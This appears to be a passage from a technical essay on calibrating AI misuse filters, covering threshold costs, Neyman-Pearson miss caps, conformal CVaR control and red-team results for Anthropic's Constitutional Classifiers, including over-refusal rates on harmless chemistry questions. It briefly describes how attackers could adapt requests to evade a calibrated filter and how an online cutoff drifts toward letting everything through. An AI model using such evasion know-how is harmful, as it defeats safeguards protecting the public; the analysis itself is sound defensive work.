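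If the costs are wrong, so is the threshold, and more data can't correct it. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and the developer assumes that a miss costs 9, when it really costs 99. The filter then uses a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Each text with a probability between the two adds an expected cost of $(f+s)(p-\tau^*)$, where $\tau^*$ is the right threshold. If 2% of texts are in this range and their average probability is 3%, the extra cost is $100 \times 0.02 \times 0.02$, or 0.04 per text. Xu and colleagues' general bound,

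$$(f+s)\,|\tau-\tau^*|\;P(p \text{ lies between } \tau \text{ and } \tau^*),$$

gives 0.18.

A developer can easily correct this mistake in a filter with accurate scores by moving the threshold. The correction can be harder if the filter was trained on CVaR, because training may have given the same score to examples that the new threshold would have to separate.

Do severity weights in training achieve anything that a lower threshold wouldn't? A recent experiment suggests that they achieve little. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained models to predict when simulated robots would fail, with severities of 1 for straying off course, 5 for a near-miss and 25 for a collision. The results for logistic regression were:

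| Method | Recall on severe failures | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that balance the classes | 0.851 | 14.3% |
| Moved threshold | 0.918 | 23.7% |
| Severity weights | 0.985 | 33.3% |
| Severity weights adjusted for speed, distance and sensor quality | 0.998 | 49.9% |

The large apparent advantage of severity weights over a moved threshold came mostly from flagging more often. When Ferzana compared the methods at the same false-positive rate (last column), the advantage shrank to 0.986 against 0.984.

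These are simple models of robots, and the main simulation had no collisions, so "severe" there means a near-miss. In a separate simulation with 108 collisions, the adjusted weights raised recall on collisions from 0.850 to 0.984, but the false-positive rate was 79.9%. Still, comparing methods at equal false-positive rates is the right test, and the published CVaR results on toxic comments don't include it.

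### Capping the miss rate

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the developer caps the rate of one kind of error and minimises the rate of the other, without using severities. For example, the developer could choose the filter with the lowest false-positive rate among those whose false-negative rate is at most $r$.

Setting the threshold so that the filter misses a share $r$ of the harmful examples in a sample doesn't reliably keep the true miss rate below $r$, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the sample's as below it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), Tong, Feng and Li tried the equivalent method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the classifiers stayed under the cap, and cross-validation did no better.

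Their own method works with any model that produces a score. Applied to misses, it goes like this:

1. Set aside $n$ harmful examples and train the filter on the rest of the data.
2. Score the $n$ examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each $k$, consider using the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, so that the filter misses $k-1$ of the $n$ examples. The probability that its true miss rate exceeds $r$ is at most
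$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\,r^j(1-r)^{n-j}.$$
4. Choose the largest $k$ for which this probability is at most $\delta$, for instance 5%.

With 1,000 harmful examples and a 5% cap on the miss rate, the filter may miss at most 38 of them, rather than the 50 allowed by applying the cap directly to the sample. The stricter limit gives confidence that the miss rate on new examples will also stay within the cap.

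If even the lowest score doesn't meet the condition in step 4, no threshold taken from the sample does. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) sets the minimum sample size at the number of clean results needed to rule out a miss rate of $r$. For a cap of 5% with 95% confidence, that number is 59. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, use looser defaults, a cap of 10% with 90% confidence, which require 22. The 20 mass-casualty requests in the running example would be two too few even for those defaults.

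The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the filter was trained. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the number of training examples affects only how often harmless texts are blocked. A bad filter can meet a cap on misses by blocking nearly everything. With a sample of 59, a single harmful text that scores 0.001 would lower the threshold to 0.001.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. If some examples labelled harmful are harmless, they will tend to have low scores and pull the threshold down. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that label noise can make the original method too conservative, and adjusts the choice of $k$ to compensate. CVaR training can learn the wrong answers from the same labels, whereas the threshold method errs on the safer side by flagging too much content.

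A cap on the miss rate also helps when the mix of traffic is unknown. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies this method, called Neyman-Pearson classification, to text classification. It gives an example in which the more important class becomes half as common as the other. The threshold that minimises overall error shifts and misclassifies 25.7% of the important class, while the Neyman-Pearson threshold doesn't move and misclassifies 5%.

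If a filter has a separate score for each class of harm, a developer can repeat the procedure for each class. The caps on the false-negative rate could be 10% for everyday abuse, 5% for serious crime and 1% for help with causing mass casualties. The filter blocks a text if any score exceeds the threshold for its class. Each class's false-negative rate then stays under its cap, since the other scores can only catch more of the harmful texts. To have 95% confidence in all three caps together, the developer can use $\delta = 5\%/3$ for each.

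Capping the false-negative rate for each class directly addresses the problem that averages hide. It doesn't require invented severities, and a good result on insults can't make up for a bad one on weapons. However, a 1% cap requires several hundred independent examples of mass-casualty requests, and false alarms can add up across classes. If 14 classes each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic, the total could be as high as 1.4%. Choosing the caps also involves an implicit judgment of severity, because setting a stricter cap on one class means accepting more false alarms for each miss it prevents.

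### Setting a threshold to bound the tail

A developer can also choose a threshold that keeps CVaR itself below a target. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this for a chatbot whose answers pass through an automatic toxicity score. The score may be biased, so they calibrate it against human ratings:

1. Take a random sample of prompts, generate many answers to each, and have people rate every answer for toxicity.
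2. For each possible cutoff, keep the answers that the automatic score puts below it. Record the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt, or zero if none are.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these ratings over the prompts, and add an allowance for sampling error.
4. Use the highest cutoff for which the total is within the target, provided every lower cutoff also meets it.

In use, the chatbot generates answers until one falls below the cutoff. The method makes no assumptions about the language model or the automatic score. If the score is poor, the chatbot just has to generate more answers to find an acceptable one. But the method assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as those in use, and its guarantee holds only approximately for a finite sample.

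Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, with 40 answers each from Meta's Llama 2 7B. They set the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and measured CVaR on the rest, at tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. CVaR stayed within the target in all their tests, and a better automatic score made the method more efficient. But a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rated the answers in place of people, and a copy retrained on biased data produced the automatic scores.

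The tails were also large. A 10% tail of 6,000 prompts contains 600, whereas the worst misses of a misuse filter might number fewer than ten. A filter that made the same mistakes as filter A but caught all 20 mass-casualty requests would have a CVaR of 10.3 at 1%. The method would add about 2.2 for sampling error, giving an upper limit of 12.5. But a filter that missed no mass-casualty requests in a sample of 10,000 requests could still have a true rate of 3 such misses per 10,000, which would raise its CVaR to about 310. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that ratings vary continuously, and severities of 1, 20 and 10,000 don't.

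In this example, the main method is far too optimistic about the rare class. The paper also tests more cautious versions that do have guarantees for finite samples, but the simplest of them is useless here because it gives every filter a limit of 10,000, the worst possible result.

### Training with the threshold in mind

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, build on a simpler method that controls an average loss. It requires

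$$\frac{B+\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\tau)}{n+1} \le r,$$

where $\ell_i(\tau)$ is the loss on the $i$-th calibration example at threshold $\tau$, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The method acts as if one more example had come in with the worst possible result. For a miss rate of 1%, it needs at least 99 harmful examples, with no misses among them. That is about a third of what Neyman-Pearson requires at 95% confidence, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over many calibration samples, so any particular threshold may exceed the target.

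To control CVaR, Yeh and colleagues replace each loss $\ell$ with $t + (\ell - t)_+/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction and $t$ is a number chosen on separate data. With 10,000 requests, a top severity of 10,000 and a tail of 1%, the imaginary extra request adds about 100 to the estimate. The estimate for the filter that catches all 20 mass-casualty requests would be about 110, which is less misleading than 12.5.

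Controlling risk with a threshold alone can produce many false positives. Yeh and colleagues tested this on colonoscopy images, where a model marks the pixels that belong to a growth. When set to miss at most 1% of those pixels, the standard method had false-positive rates of up to 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning before setting the threshold didn't solve the problem.

They instead fine-tune the model for the threshold at which it will be used. They split each training batch in half and use one half to find the threshold that meets the target miss rate. They measure false positives at that threshold on the other half, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce them, accounting for how the threshold moves as the model changes. After training, they set the final threshold on new data. This cut false positives by an average of 23% to 42% across target miss rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the actual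 miss rates stayed within those targets.

This is the best evidence here that moving a threshold isn't always enough. But the gain came from training for the constraint, which in this test was an ordinary miss rate. Yeh and colleagues did test CVaR, but on running a battery that buys and sells electricity, not on toxic or dangerous text. At tails of 1% to 10%, their method met the limits on financial risk and improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over a control applied after training. Both uses also require exchangeable data, meaning the order of the examples carries no information, and losses that only rise or only fall as the threshold moves.

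### When users adapt to the filter

All of these guarantees assume that later requests will resemble the calibration examples, but users who want harmful answers have a reason to write requests that don't. Suppose a threshold lets through 1% of the weapons requests in the calibration data. If attackers learn to write requests like that 1%, the miss rate on real requests could approach 100%, even though the guarantee would still hold for the original mix of requests.

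Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, remove the assumption by adjusting the cutoff continuously. In each round, the method does the following:

1. Apply the current cutoff and observe the loss $\ell$.
2. Compute $t + (\ell - t)_+/\alpha$, where $t$ is a running estimate of where the tail begins.
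3. If the result is above the target, lower the cutoff in proportion to the excess. If it is below the target, raise the cutoff in the same way.
4. Update $t$ using all the losses so far.

After $T$ rounds, the CVaR of all the losses so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. This bound holds even if the examples are dependent, their distribution changes, or an opponent sees the current cutoff before choosing what to send.

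That constant grows quickly as the tail shrinks. For losses between 0 and 1, and ignoring a smaller term, the bound on the excess falls to 0.1 after about 23,000 rounds at a tail of 15%, but only after about 660 million at a tail of 1%. The bound is worst-case, so the method may well do better in practice.

The toxicity test used answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a target of 0.1 and a tail of 15%, again with Detoxify in place of human raters. The answers came from a stable distribution in one setting, gradually became more toxic in another, and also had sudden jumps in a third. The online method brought CVaR close to the target in all three. A fixed cutoff, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples by the 2025 method, kept CVaR far below the target, so it rejected more answers than necessary. The test therefore shows that the online method is less wasteful, but not that it can restore safety when a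 fixed cutoff has become unsafe. The changes in the answers also followed a preset schedule, so the test didn't include users responding to the filter.

The method still needs bounded losses and the true loss in every round. The second requirement is a serious difficulty for a misuse filter, because a miss is a harmful text that the filter failed to flag. Someone would have to judge every text that gets through, or at least a sample, and the damage from a weapons request might not be visible for months.

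Rare catastrophes pose a worse problem. When nothing bad happens, the method keeps raising the cutoff, because it is designed to use up the whole risk allowance. With the settings in the toxicity test, each harmless round soon raises the cutoff by 0.005. After about 100 such rounds, a cutoff of 0.5 would reach 1, where nearly everything gets through, and it would come down only after a bad answer got past it. This is acceptable for rude answers, which are frequent and individually not very harmful. For mass-casualty requests, the first correction could come too late, so a developer would need to set a maximum cutoff.

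### A filter for one severe domain

A developer can also give a rare class its own filter, as OpenAI did for biology. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In such a filter, dangerous requests make up the whole harmful class, so insults can't dominate the average. This changes the training data, but the loss is still based on ordinary cross-entropy.

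The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describe what the filter should block and what it should allow. Anthropic builds the filters in these steps:

1. Write the rules. The permitted side includes subjects such as common medicines and high-school chemistry.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every rule.
3. Translate and rephrase these examples, add automatically generated attacks, and mix in a large pool of harmless conversations.
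4. Fine-tune one language model to judge the user's input, and another to judge the answer as the chatbot writes it, so that the system can stop partway through.
5. Choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits.

The last step is Neyman-Pearson classification with the errors swapped, because it caps false alarms rather than misses. This cap is easy to check because harmless conversations are plentiful, but the miss rate has no guaranteed limit. Adding examples generated from the permitted rules improved robustness at the chosen false-alarm limits by over 40%, probably because they help the classifier learn where the boundary lies.

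Written rules solve part of the small-sample problem. A developer can use them to generate thousands of examples for a class with only 20 real ones, and can add a rule when a new danger appears. But the generated examples cover only what the rules describe and what the language model can produce from them.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a deployed product.

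An improved version, for chemical weapons only, blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The average hides a very uneven burden, however:

| Harmless content | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 0.38% (increase in refusals) |
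| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (on top of the chatbot's own refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions | 26.05% |

The false-positive rate on GPQA is nearly 70 times the rate on ordinary conversations. Like an average false-negative rate, an average false-positive rate can hide a badly treated class, in this case people who do advanced chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers had fewer false alarms on both benchmarks at the same level of robustness. They conclude that the problem mostly reflects the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. If so, a better model would help more than a different training objective.

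### Newer versions and their false alarms

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the newest figures, from December 2025. The new system has a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations and checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. The final score combines the two. The paper compares four systems, and counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

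| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate fell from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But the earlier design, retrained and with a new threshold, refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall doesn't come from the new architecture. The new architecture's clearest improvement is that it needs less computation. A rate of 0.05% still means refusing 500 conversations in every million. If one in a million were a real request for help with a weapon, the system would refuse hundreds of harmless conversations for each real request it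 caught.

The evidence that the newest system is the most robust is weak. Its rate is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The systems also protected different chatbots. Still, no participant found a method that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail.

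It's also unclear whether advanced chemists are better off. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but this would barely change the average false-positive rate over all traffic. A separate rate for each field of science would be more informative.

Within each conversation, the probe's training gives more weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. These are the worst errors in a harmless conversation but the most nearly correct scores in a harmful one, so the weighting resembles tail aversion for false alarms but not for misses. It clearly helped, particularly when combined with averaging the scores over neighbouring words, so changing the loss can be worthwhile even when the data stay the same.

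The probe and the external classifier together also let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and their errors were less similar than those of two external classifiers. For a developer who already runs a probe, adding a different kind of filter is probably a better use of effort than retraining the probe on CVaR.

A separate filter still has the averaging problem, because its domain has easy and hard parts. Of the 113 reports of attacks that participants submitted in the test of the 2025 prototype, only four got a substantial answer to the best-protected of the ten questions, but more than 30 got one to the worst-protected. A developer could split the domain again, with a threshold for each kind of weapon, or use label CVaR across the kinds. Either way, each kind would need enough of its own test examples, written by people who know the subject.
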